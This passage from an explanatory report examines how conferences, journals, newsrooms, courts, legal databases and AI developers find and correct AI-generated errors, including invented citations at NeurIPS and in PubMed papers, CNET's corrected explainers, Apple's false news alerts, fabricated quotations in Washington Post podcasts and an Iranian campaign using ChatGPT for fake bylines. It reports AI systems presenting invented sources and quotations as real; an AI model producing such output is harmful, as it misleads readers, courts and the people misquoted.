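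This method solves much of the false-positive problem, because errors that occur at a constant rate cancel out. But any other change after 2022 that made references harder to match would also be counted as invention. The researchers found more unmatched references in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which supports their interpretation. The total of 146,932 is partly a projection, because their data ended in August 2025 and they assumed the trend continued to December.

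For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 invented references in August 2025, about twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years. Topaz's team searched only the part of the archive that is open for reuse, and counted only references that had an identifier and failed every search. Zhao's estimate includes everything above the old error rate. Topaz's Lancet figure is therefore better evidence that particular papers contain fakes, while Zhao's is probably closer to the full extent of the problem. Both audits found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024.

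Neither audit proves that AI invented a given reference. Topaz's team also mentions deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or poor-quality manuscripts, as possible causes. The team found 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025 that had the same two core authors and a total of 15 invented references. The papers covered subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria.

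### Why expert reviewers missed the fakes

At least three reviewers had read each of the NeurIPS papers, and the conference had told reviewers to flag hallucinations. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, examined the 100 citations GPTZero had flagged to find out why reviewers missed them. Two-thirds had nothing in common with any real work, and 27 mixed real and false details.

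Ansari suggests that busy reviewers use shortcuts, such as asking whether a title suits the subject, whether they recognize the authors and whether the link works. Invented citations often pass these checks. One gave the arXiv number of a real paper with a different title and different authors, so a reviewer who clicked on it and glanced at the page might have been satisfied. Ansari inferred these shortcuts from the citations and did not interview reviewers. The paper also reports that all 100 citations failed in more than one way, but this result was almost inevitable because the coding scheme gave every citation a primary and a secondary type of failure.

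"Firstname Lastname" suggests a simpler explanation, that the reviewers did not read the reference lists. Their main job is to judge the argument and the experiments. At three minutes a reference, checking a list of 40 would take two hours, nearly all of it spent confirming that real papers exist. The reviewers are volunteers, and submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, to 21,575.

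Most affected papers also contain few fakes to notice. Of the 53 at NeurIPS, 49 had only one or two of the published fakes, and Topaz's team found only one or two fakes in 91% of its affected papers. Sakai and colleagues think that only someone who works on almost the same subject as the cited paper is likely to spot a fake. A reviewer may know only part of the literature a paper cites.

Authors can miss fake references for similar reasons. Sakai and colleagues point out that a false entry may come from Google Scholar or reference management software, which authors tend to trust. Zhao and colleagues report that, on arXiv, senior authors whose papers had unmatched references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors. People new to a field know fewer of its papers, so they are less likely to recognize that a cited paper doesn't exist.

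### Rejecting papers before publication

Conferences have been strictest when they found fake citations before publication. In 2026 the chairs of ACL ran a checker on the final versions of accepted papers, had senior committee members confirm each flag, and rejected more than 100 papers, knowing that some authors might already have booked travel. They argued that a citation is a formal claim about another work, that authors are responsible for every citation, and that citing a nonexistent source breaks the conference's ethics policy "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", so they did not have to prove that anyone had used AI. Authors can resubmit, but only through the normal process.

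ICLR also rejects papers with invented references, which it treats as a violation of its code of ethics. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of citation checkers, ICLR ran an automated checker on its 2026 submissions, rejected papers with references it had confirmed were fake, and reported that the checker had a significant rate of false positives.

EMNLP went further in 2026. It uses GPTZero's checker on every submission, and senior committee members examine the flags. GPTZero writes that a paper with "any unverifiable reference" may be rejected and that all its authors may be barred from the 2026 and 2027 conferences. The word "unverifiable" is worrying, because a real thesis or technical report can be hard to verify. A two-year ban is also a heavy penalty for a co-author who did not work on the bibliography. Sakai and colleagues, whose audit included EMNLP, argue that an invented citation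 alone should not lead to immediate punishment, partly because the author may have copied it from a faulty database. They would rather give authors tools to check their papers before submission.

The journal publisher Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that when a manuscript has doubtful references, it returns the manuscript to its authors to fix. It usually rejects the manuscript if the doubtful references are more than a small proportion of the total or seriously affect the integrity of the work.

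Preprint servers check references less, and arXiv's moderators do not routinely audit them. But the moderators tend to reject papers with other faults, and some of those papers also contain invented references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that invented references were 4.5 times as common in them as in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of invented references got past the moderators. arXiv has since become stricter, and Badalova and Mayr cite a Nature report that researchers who use hallucinated references will face a ban.

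Peer review removes few unmatched references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and were later published in journals, and 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions.

### Correcting, retracting or leaving published papers

NeurIPS had already published its 53 papers when GPTZero reported the fake references. The conference's board told Goldman that the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated" and announced no action against them. It suggested that an author might have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. That would better explain a citation with a real title and the wrong authors than the many that resemble no real work. GPTZero notes that the conference's own policy allows it to reject a paper or revoke its acceptance over hallucinated citations. *machine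 learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post critical of the board, asks whether the papers should be retracted or corrected, and what one fake reference reveals about the rest of a paper.

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, who have both edited leading medical journals, argued in a commentary on the Lancet audit that a paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. They said that authors accept responsibility for the whole paper and that retractions would make other authors check more carefully. But David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how the citation supports the study's results. Topaz agrees with Resnik. He would retract a paper whose conclusions depend on invented references, and mentions one in which 18 of 30 references appear to be fake. For one or two incidental fakes, he thinks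 a correction may be more proportionate.

Resnik and Topaz ask whether the findings still hold, which is the usual test for a retraction. Bauchner and Rivara are more concerned with the authors' conduct. One of Retraction Watch's commenters, who reviews papers, goes further, arguing that an invented citation proves the authors did not read what they cited, so nothing else in the paper deserves trust. This argument is persuasive for a paper with 18 fake references, but weaker for a laboratory study with one bad reference in its introduction, because the measurements don't depend on that reference. Review articles are a harder case because their findings come entirely from other papers, and Topaz's team found that their rate of invented references was 57% higher than that of other types of paper.

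Journals are also cautious about alleging misconduct. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct requires intent and that an author's institution has to decide whether there was any. A reference checker can't supply evidence of intent.

Publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the Lancet audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. As far as anyone knows, few of them had refused to act, and many probably didn't know the references were fake until the audit appeared.

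## Searches of earlier work, and errors that survive a correction

When someone finds a published AI error, the institution still has to find out what else the same writer or software got wrong and where the error has spread. The teams that audited research papers could search thousands of them with software. A newsroom usually has to go through its own archive, and often starts only because an outsider has complained.

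### CNET's review of 77 stories

In November 2022 the American technology news site CNET began using its own AI engine to draft short explainers on personal finance. They ran under the byline "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to hover over it to learn that AI was involved. The news site Futurism drew attention to the articles in January 2023. Connie Guglielmo, CNET's editor-in-chief, responded in a post on 16 January, saying that an expert editor had fact-checked every article.

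Futurism then read an explainer on compound interest that Guglielmo had highlighted in her post. Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) lists three mistakes in it. The explainer said that $10,000 saved at 3% would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300. It said that one-year certificates of deposit, a kind of fixed-term savings account, compound only once, although some compound daily. It also said that someone with a $25,000 car loan at 4% pays a flat $1,000 in interest each year. The interest shrinks as the borrower repays the loan, and over five years it comes to about $2,625, roughly half of what the explainer implied.

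CNET corrected the article the same day. The notice, which Vice's *CNET Defends Use of AI Blogger After Embarrassing 163-Word Correction* prints in full, also corrected a mistake that Futurism had missed, a confusion between two ways of stating an interest rate. CNET's staff had evidently checked for errors beyond those Futurism reported. They also added a note to almost all the other AI-drafted stories saying that CNET was checking them for accuracy, so readers had some warning before anyone knew which stories were wrong.

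On 25 January, Guglielmo announced the results of CNET's check of all 77 stories. A small number had needed "substantial correction", and several had minor faults such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague language. Thorbecke points out in *Plagued with errors* that Guglielmo gave no figure for either group or for the total. The Verge's *CNET Found Errors in More Than Half Of Its AI-Written Stories* (2023) put the total at 41.

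Some errors are hard to class as substantial or minor. If an article gives a loan rate of 6.9% as 9.6%, only two digits have changed places, but a borrower comparing loans could lose money. In some of the 41 corrections, CNET reported no factual error, only that it had replaced phrases that were "not entirely original". According to MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected*, Guglielmo said that in a handful of stories an editor had misused the plagiarism checker or the checker had missed copied wording.

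### What a full check can measure

Before CNET's editors reviewed the 77 stories, outsiders had shown factual errors in one of them, or 1.3%. After the review, 53% carried corrections. The first figure is very weak evidence about the other 76 stories, because Futurism had chosen the compound interest article for the attention Guglielmo had given it. Complaints also depend on how many people read a story, how much they know and whether they bother to write. The editors checked every story, including those no one had questioned, so they knew what share of the stories they examined needed correcting.

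Van den Bos searched Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter and found unverifiable quotations in 15 of 53 posts, a figure that can be used as a rate for the same reason. Charlotin's count of court decisions can't be used to calculate a rate because it leaves out the fakes that nobody caught.

CNET's 53% figure doesn't show how many more mistakes the AI engine made than human writers would have, because nobody checked 77 comparable stories by human writers. The editors were also reviewing their own newsroom's work, and CNET's editors had already approved these stories once. The review covered only CNET, but The Decoder (2023) reports that its owner, Red Ventures, had deployed AI systems on other sites, including Bankrate and CreditCards.com.

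### Business Insider's 40 essays

CNET knew which stories its software had drafted, but Business Insider had no list of fake contributors. After Press Gazette exposed Margaux Blanchard in August 2025, Business Insider removed her two essays and searched "tens of thousands of records", according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Wired Retracts Article By 'AI Freelancer'*. On 2 September it removed 38 more essays under other names and deleted 19 author pages.

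The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* looked at archived copies of the essays. The oldest dated from April 2024 and had been online for more than 16 months. One author claimed to have bought a house near Houston in 2019, but a reverse-image search traced the photograph supplied to a new house for sale in Dallas. The picture of the kitchen matched one in a Facebook group in Kenya. "Tim Stevensen", who wrote about his daughters, had sent in a family photograph that another man had published in a British newspaper months earlier.

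The Daily Beast's AI detector did not rate the essays as AI-written, and Business Insider told the Post it had not determined whether anyone had used AI. AI use is therefore only suspected. The false photographs and contradictory details about families are good evidence of deception, whoever wrote the text.

Business Insider's search led it to remove 40 first-person essays, but that count doesn't give an error rate. The search could easily have missed a fake author who kept the details consistent. It would be fairer to compare the 40 with the essays the site bought from outside contributors over the same period than with its total output, which a company source told the Daily Beast is about 70,000 articles a year.

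### A notice that names no falsehood

Business Insider replaced each removed essay with a single sentence saying that it "didn't meet Business Insider's standards". Readers could not tell from this whether the author was invented, a fact was wrong or the writing was poor.

Jamie Heller, the editor-in-chief, told her staff in a memo that the site had removed the essays over concerns about "the authors' identity or veracity" (reproduced by Roush (2025) in *Business Insider EIC*). The public note told readers less, although it could have included that phrase.

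A publisher has reason to be careful, since it may not know who sent an essay and could accuse the wrong person of fraud. One supposed author wrote to the Post from a real academic address to say they had no connection with the Gmail account that had been answering its questions. But a vague note doesn't protect someone in that position, because it leaves their name attached to work that fell below an unstated standard. A note saying that the site could not confirm the author's identity would have been accurate and fair.

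Publishers have given specific reasons for removals on this scale. In 2022 the New York public radio station WNYC took down 45 stories by one writer. The station said that 42 contained unattributed passages from other sources and that the writer had already published the other three elsewhere, according to CJR's *WNYC removes dozens of articles over attribution issues* (2022).

### Searching a lawyer's other filings

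Courts can search a person's earlier work more easily than newsrooms can, because dockets record who filed each document. Above the Law's *Biglaw AI Apocalypse Brews* (2025) describes one such search, in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*. The law firm Goldberg Segalla had admitted that a motion cited a nonexistent case supplied by ChatGPT, and had parted ways with the partner involved. The plaintiffs then searched the docket and asked for sanctions, alleging many more false citations. These allegations come from an opposing party, but the court can check each one.

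The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) led to the suspension of two immigration lawyers. The judges identified other cases in which the lawyers had filed briefs with similar problems, and ordered them to explain those as well. The clients in those other cases may not have known about the problems.

### Copies that a correction does not reach

A publisher can correct only the copies it controls. CNN's report on the CNET corrections, for example, also appears on the website of ABC 17 News, a local station that carries CNN's stories. If CNN found a mistake in the report, the station would have to change its own copy. Search engines answer queries from stored versions of pages, so they may show the old wording until they revisit the page. Web archives keep old versions on purpose. The Daily Beast used one to examine Business Insider's essays, but a reader who opens an archived essay won't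 see the note that later replaced it.

An invented source can also spread beyond the text where it first appeared, because people copy references from one another. Techdirt describes a California case in which a hallucinated citation began in a blog post on Reddit. A client copied it into a declaration, and the client's lawyer used it in a letter. The opposing lawyer put it into a draft order, the judge signed the order, and the citation later appeared in filings on appeal.

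Each person in that chain could assume that the one before had looked up the case. The opposing lawyer would normally have had the best reason to check, but helped give the citation a judge's authority. Nobody after the original blogger needed AI to pass the error on. Deleting the Reddit post would not have corrected the letter or the order.

Zhao and colleagues found Google Scholar entries for works that exist only in other papers' reference lists. A student who searches for one of these titles will find the entry, and may assume the work is real and cite it again. Correcting the paper that first cited the work won't necessarily remove the entry, since other papers may have repeated the reference by then.

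### How legal databases display a case that does not exist

American lawyers have two major research services, Westlaw and Lexis, so a warning on them can reach a lawyer who is looking up a case. The University of North Carolina's law library has described how both services developed ways to handle invented cases.

The difficulty began on 22 June 2023, when Judge Castel discussed the fake cases by name in his sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* and attached the text of one, "Varghese", watermarked with an instruction not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the full text of "Varghese" into their databases and turned its citations into links. A lawyer searching for decisions on bankruptcy and airline deadlines might then have found a passage from the invented case in a trusted database. Even people who knew about the fakes could cite them by mistake, as the lawyers defending Schwartz's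 firm did when they listed three of them as authorities.

The databases could not delete "Varghese", because it was part of an official opinion and the reason for the punishment. Within a few days they had replaced its searchable text with an image and added disclaimers. Readers can still see what ChatGPT wrote, but a search for a phrase from it should no longer bring it up.

Both services now put a warning at the top of any decision that discusses invented citations, and aim to leave those citations unlinked. An invented case often carries the volume and page number of a real one, as "Varghese" did, so software that reads only the number would link the fake case to a genuine decision and make the fake look real. Both databases have occasionally made such links. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a system to block them, and it planned to tell readers whether the case, the quotation or the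 account of the ruling was fictional.

Westlaw's warning says that the citations probably came from AI tools used by a party or lawyer and "are not attributable to the Court". That is true of *Mata* but would be false of Judge Wingate's corrected order, where the court itself cited the nonexistent case. Lexis's new warning says that the decision refers to "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", which would be accurate for both.

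On 5 June 2026 Lexis had 889 decisions with its older warning and Westlaw had 797. Charlotin's database listed 1,058 American cases at the start of that month. The three collections differ in what they cover, so their totals can't be used to work out how many decisions are missing a warning. Westlaw changed the wording of its notice without announcing it, as far as the UNC librarian could tell. The librarian noticed only because an alert that searched for the old wording stopped working.

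For "Varghese", the warnings seem to have worked. By Lexis's count, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by June 2026, but only one had cited "Varghese": the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher v. Experian*, which was disciplining a lawyer over AI errors. The count is one of the few direct measures of whether an invented source has spread, but it covers only judges' decisions, so it would miss a brief that cited "Varghese" if no judge mentioned it. "Varghese" is also the most notorious fake case in American law, and judges are less likely to recognize an obscure one.

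### A corrected brief with more invented material

Lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, sued several Nevada brothels on behalf of a woman the court calls JD2. Judge Andrew Gordon dismissed her claims, and she asked him to reconsider. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) is scornful of the group, but it quotes at length from Gordon's order on what followed.

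The motion to reconsider contained AI hallucinations. A defendant, Bistro, responded that some of the sources did not exist, some quotations were not in the sources cited, and some cases did not support the points they were cited for. JD2's lawyers dismissed this as quibbling and filed a reply brief that contained misquotations, which Bistro also reported. About a month later, the lawyers filed several lists of corrections, an amended reply and an amended motion. Gordon wrote that "the amended motion still contained AI hallucinations".

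A local lawyer had used AI on the original filings and accepted responsibility. Judge Gordon credited him for that but refused to put all the blame on him, because six NCOSE attorneys were also on the case and were supposed to double-check his citations. One of them told Gordon that they had not read Bistro's response to the motion, which he called "itself disturbing". She also admitted drafting the amended filings. Gordon granted sanctions, struck the false filings and refused to reconsider the dismissal.

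Bistro's complaints gave the lawyers a list of errors to fix, but an opponent can list only the errors it finds, and replacement text can introduce new ones. Suppose five of a brief's 20 citations are invented. The opponent finds four of them, and the lawyer replaces those four using the same method as before. If that method still invents one citation in four, an average of one replacement will also be invented. After the lawyer has dealt with every complaint, the brief would then contain two invented citations, the one the opponent missed and the new one.

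Someone who did not write the correction therefore has to check all of it, including the parts nobody has questioned. CNET's staff did some of this when they looked beyond the three errors Futurism had reported in the compound interest article and found another. The NCOSE attorneys were poorly placed to do it because they had not read the complaint before the reply was filed.

Other lawyers have added false statements or citations while correcting or defending a brief. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit found that the lawyers had made knowingly or recklessly false statements even in their "Motion to Correct". In the New York foreclosure appeal with 23 fake cases, NYSBA reports that the lawyer admitted "a serious error" in the reply brief and then cited more nonexistent cases. At the hearing, the lawyer argued that 90% of the citations were accurate. This did not impress the court, and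 a judge would still have to look up every citation to find the other 10%.

An opponent who finds errors in a brief may also have to tell the judge, because the lawyer who filed the brief may not correct it. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, draws this lesson from *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York case in which another party's lawyers had privately sent a detailed list of false citations and asked for a corrected brief.

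Barago also describes a court that let a defendant refile its motion with all the hallucinated citations removed, but ordered that the defendant "shall not replace those citations with new authority or argument". This made the correction easier to check, because the judge could compare the two versions and confirm that the new one only removed material. An invented citation that nobody had noticed could still remain.

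## What AI companies detect and correct themselves

Correcting a newspaper article or withdrawing a legal brief doesn't change the software that made the mistake, and it may make the same mistake for another user. The company that runs the software can change it, withdraw a feature or close a user's account, but it often doesn't know that an error has been published. When Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases in *Mata*, his requests and the invented answers passed through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could not have told from them that his colleague would file the cases in a federal court, and Avianca's lawyers, who saw the filing, did not see the conversation.

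### Apple's false headlines

In December 2024, some iPhone users received an alert under the BBC's name saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. This was false, and the BBC had never reported it. The alert came from Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that summarized notifications from other companies' apps and displayed the summaries next to the apps' logos.

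The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that the same feature turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested". Headlines are so short that losing a word or two can change their meaning. Willison believed that a small model on the phone wrote the summaries. If so, they would not have passed through Apple's servers, where the company could check them, and Apple would have depended on users to report mistakes.

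Apple declined to comment when the BBC first complained, according to Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*. The BBC complained again on 3 January 2025. AppleInsider reports that one new alert had named Luke Littler world darts champion before he had played the final. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple promised that month to release an update labelling AI-written summaries. The label would not have stopped false headlines from reaching readers.

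After more criticism, and another error in a summary of Washington Post content, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in mid-January, about five weeks after the first complaint. This stopped the errors in every news app, including errors nobody had reported, which no publisher could have done. In its statement, Apple promised to improve the feature but offered no correction to people who had read the false claim that Mangione shot himself. An alert disappears once the user dismisses it, so a correction notice can't be added to it later, as it can to a newspaper article.

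Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, said Apple's news summaries should not return until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. That would be a permanent ban, since no company can guarantee that a language model will never make a mistake. Apple planned weaker safeguards. According to Silicon Republic, these were a warning that the feature was unfinished and could make errors, italic type for the summaries, and a way to turn them off for a single app from the lock screen. Apple brought news summaries back later in 2025 with iOS 26. Users had to opt in, and Apple warned them that summarizing could change a headline's meaning.

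The BBC may soon depend more on Apple's software to represent its work correctly. PodSubs' *BBC reporting will help shape answers from Apple’s new Siri AI* (November 2026) announced that Apple's voice assistant would use BBC journalism.

### The Washington Post's podcasts

The Washington Post knew that its AI podcasts contained errors before it released them. "Your Personal Podcast", launched on 10 December 2025, turns the newspaper's reporting into audio episodes tailored to each listener. *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025) describes an internal review in which staff ran three rounds of tests, marking scripts as publishable or not. Between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed.

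Testers were told to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, so some of the failures may have been minor. But the review also concluded that more small changes to the instructions given to the AI were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes without introducing more risk". The product team still recommended launching the tool, with a label saying that it could make errors, and working on the remaining problems afterwards.

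The next morning, journalists raised concerns in the newsroom's internal standards channel (Darcy, 2025, *The Post’s A.I. ‘Disaster’*). Staff told Tani about mispronounced names, misattributed or fabricated quotations, and episodes that presented a source's opinion as the paper's own position. Some in the newsroom said a human journalist could lose their job for such errors. Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* reports that some of the product team considered the errors a normal part of rolling out a feature still in testing.

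A spokesperson defended the podcasts as a "Beta", a trial version that the paper would launch fully only if it succeeded with customers. Software companies often release trial versions to learn from their users. This works when users can recognize faults, but listeners can't recognize an invented quotation without reading the article it supposedly came from. A note in the app advised listeners to "verify information" against the source material, according to NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized* (2025). Few people who choose a podcast over an article are likely to do that.

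Four days after the launch, the paper was still defending the podcasts, and Tani mentions no correction to any episode. NPR reported that the next release would let listeners ask follow-up questions, which would produce more answers that no editor had read. Correcting the existing episodes would have been difficult because the tool tailors them to each listener. A false quotation might reach only one person, and the person misquoted would be unlikely to hear it.

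CNET learned how many of its AI-written stories needed correcting after it had published them. The Post had comparable information in advance and chose to publish anyway.

### Seven names on OpenAI's accounts

In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, OpenAI described an Iranian campaign it called "Bogus Bylines". Its operators had invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly living in the United States, and placed almost 100 articles under their names in more than a dozen outlets.

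According to Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026), the operators gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked whether it met a particular outlet's guidelines for contributors. ChatGPT suggested changes, and after the operators approved them, it wrote an email offering the article to the editor. They also had it write a professional biography for "Michael Harrison", one of the seven. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) adds that they typed their instructions in Persian and hid their location with VPNs, services that route internet traffic through another place.

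An editor who received one of these articles saw a polished draft, a suitable covering email and a name with earlier publications and social media profiles. Each of these made the writer more believable, as Daniel Robson's earlier columns had for the Canadian editors who published him. The editor could not see the Persian instructions, or that the same operation was preparing articles under six other names for other outlets. OpenAI could see both in the accounts the operation used on its service. It is normal for an honest freelancer to want help with English or a covering email, but it is much harder to find an innocent reason for inventing an American journalist's life story and pitching articles in that name.

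The Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, published a column about the war with Iran under the name "Ervin B. Hoskins". According to a Washington Post investigation that Mina summarizes, the column came from PeaceVoice, an organization that had supplied the paper with articles for years. David Adlerstein, the publisher, found the column thoughtful and did not check the author's identity. PeaceVoice had not known about the deception either, and later tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions.

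Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also had part of the evidence. It came across the name Michael Harrison in March 2026 when it stopped an Iranian campaign, Iran Journal reports. In August it removed Hoskins's Instagram account. Information displayed on some of Hoskins's other profiles also pointed to activity in Iran, so an editor who knew where to look might have become suspicious. The earliest article that OpenAI identified dates from July 2025, about 15 months before the company's report.

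OpenAI banned the accounts and shared information with the relevant authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It could not remove the articles. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Middle East Monitor, which had run at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers, took down their author pages. Daily Kos, an American political site, still had Hoskins's posts online when NPR published its report. They were in a section where anyone can post without prior review, though its rules forbid pretending to be someone else.

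The operators hid who was making the arguments, but Mina points out that the arguments were not necessarily false. OpenAI's evidence established that the bylines were fake, but the articles still needed a fact-check. The company could not identify who ran the campaign, though it thought the campaign was consistent with a commercial business working for a client.

A developer sees only what people do with its own products. In an earlier case, OpenAI banned accounts, very probably Russian, that had used ChatGPT to write comments promoting a supposed research institute. The articles on the institute's website had not come from OpenAI's models. Many were copies of real academic work, some with false attributions, and OpenAI found these copies by looking at the public website.

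Account monitoring is also a poor way to find honest mistakes. A reporter who asks for a politician's latest remarks and gets an invented quotation looks like any other user. To catch the error, the developer would have to check the quotation against the politician's actual remarks and then find out whether the reporter had published it. Doing this routinely would mean reading journalists' notes and lawyers' case files, which often contain confidential material.

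### Testing assistants on the news

Developers can also learn about errors from people who test their products. One of the largest tests of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible.

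Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting. They rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and an issue of some kind in 81%.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
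|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45% figure includes answers that had sourcing problems but were not necessarily false. Sourcing was the most common problem, and an answer could fail on it by giving no source at all. Significant accuracy problems, including altered quotations, affected 20% of answers. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%.

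When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini based its answer on a comedy segment, presented the jokes as fact, altered a quotation and linked to an unrelated Telegraph video. Readers could reasonably have blamed Radio France, which Gemini named as the source. In a BBC survey of British adults published alongside the test, 42% said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

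The share of the assistants' answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the BBC's first test, published in February 2025, to 37% in the later one, counting only the BBC's results. The assistants also refused a smaller share of questions, 0.5% (17 of 3,113) compared with 3% in the first test, though this is an improvement only if the extra answers were good.

The broadcasters had a stake in the results because they were rating how competitors for their audience had used their work, and the ratings required judgement. The products they tested are also about 18 months old. Two reports from August 2026 suggest that the remaining weakness may be more about context than factual mistakes. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that six chatbots handled 30 questions based on false stories better than four search engines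 did. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement. None of these tests used the broadcasters' questions or scoring, so they can't show how much the broadcasters' 45% figure has changed.

The broadcasters published their results with a toolkit that sorts the errors into types for developers to fix. For example, the EBU lists invented links separately from real reporting credited to the wrong outlet. The broadcasters also asked developers to publish their own results regularly for each language and country. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 test and calling for "enforceable accountability" from AI companies.

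### Databases, lawsuits and reporting duties

Anyone who finds a published AI error can also report it to the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by an outside non-profit. The database groups news coverage of the same event into one entry, and includes the *Mata* filing and CNET's articles. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that uses software to collect incidents from the news. Both are useful for finding cases, but they mostly contain errors that a journalist thought worth reporting, and developers have no obligation to respond to an entry.

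People can sue a chatbot's developer for defamation if the chatbot makes false claims about them. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked, found this was untrue and didn't publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the accusation and ChatGPT carried warnings about errors. If the journalist had published it, Walters could also have sued the publication, and he would have had a stronger case that his reputation was damaged.

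In Europe, people can also use data protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date but could block answers that mentioned the person, which would block accurate information too. An engineer cannot simply replace the date as a newspaper editor would, because a language model has no separate entry for a birthday.

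A second noyb complaint, in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. ChatGPT had falsely said that he murdered two of his children, in an answer that also included his real home town. ChatGPT later began searching the web for information about people and stopped repeating the claim, but noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model. The change probably helped many other people about whom ChatGPT had given false answers, which correcting a single article could not do.

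The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires some developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These are incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider of a "high-risk" system must normally report an incident within 15 days of learning about it, and sooner in the most serious cases. The Act set most of its high-risk rules to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses the Act lists by name.

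The delay makes little difference to news errors, because general writing and news summaries are not on that list. The list does include software intended to help judges research and apply the law. An invented case in a European judge's order might be reportable if the judge had used such software and the error had breached someone's right to a fair hearing. A general search tool such as Perplexity, which Judge Wingate's clerk used, would probably fall outside the rule because its maker did not intend it for courts.

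Since August 2025 the Act has also required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind products like ChatGPT, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The duty applies whatever people use the models for, but the harm must be serious, so a fake novel in a reading list would not qualify.

| Route | Published errors it could cover | Published errors it would usually miss |
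|---|---|---|
| Public incident database | Any error that someone reports and editors accept | Errors nobody has noticed or publicized |
| Defamation claim | False statements that damage a real person or business | Invented cases, studies, books and experts |
| Data protection complaint | False personal details about a real, living person | False statements about anything else |
| EU serious-incident report | Errors that cause one of the serious harms in the Act | Most false quotations and citations |

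These routes are poorly suited to correcting invented citations. A nonexistent study has no author who could sue and no personal data to correct, and a false footnote rarely causes serious harm by itself. The incident databases can include the error, but a listing doesn't oblige anyone to fix it.

### Whether corrections reach developers

The BBC sent its complaint to Apple because Apple's software had written the headline and Apple had delivered it. Most publishers print AI errors themselves and have no general duty to tell the developer when they correct them. The New York Times would not name the tool that produced the false Poilievre quotation. Judges Neals and Wingate named ChatGPT and Perplexity, but in letters to the federal courts' administrator rather than to the developers.

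A correction notice would often be of little use to a developer. It might give the right quotation, but an engineer trying to reproduce the error would also need to know the product, the version, the request and the documents the user had supplied. Benj Edwards's account of the Ars Technica error comes much closer to providing these details. He named the tools and explained why he had switched between them, so a developer could examine both the content restriction and the paraphrase that looked like a quotation.

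An AI assistant that searches the web before answering can also find corrections without anyone sending them. It may find the New York Times's note on the Poilievre article and use the correct words. The note on Business Insider's removed essays would help much less, because it doesn't identify anything in them as false.

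## Rules adopted after the errors, and evidence on whether they work

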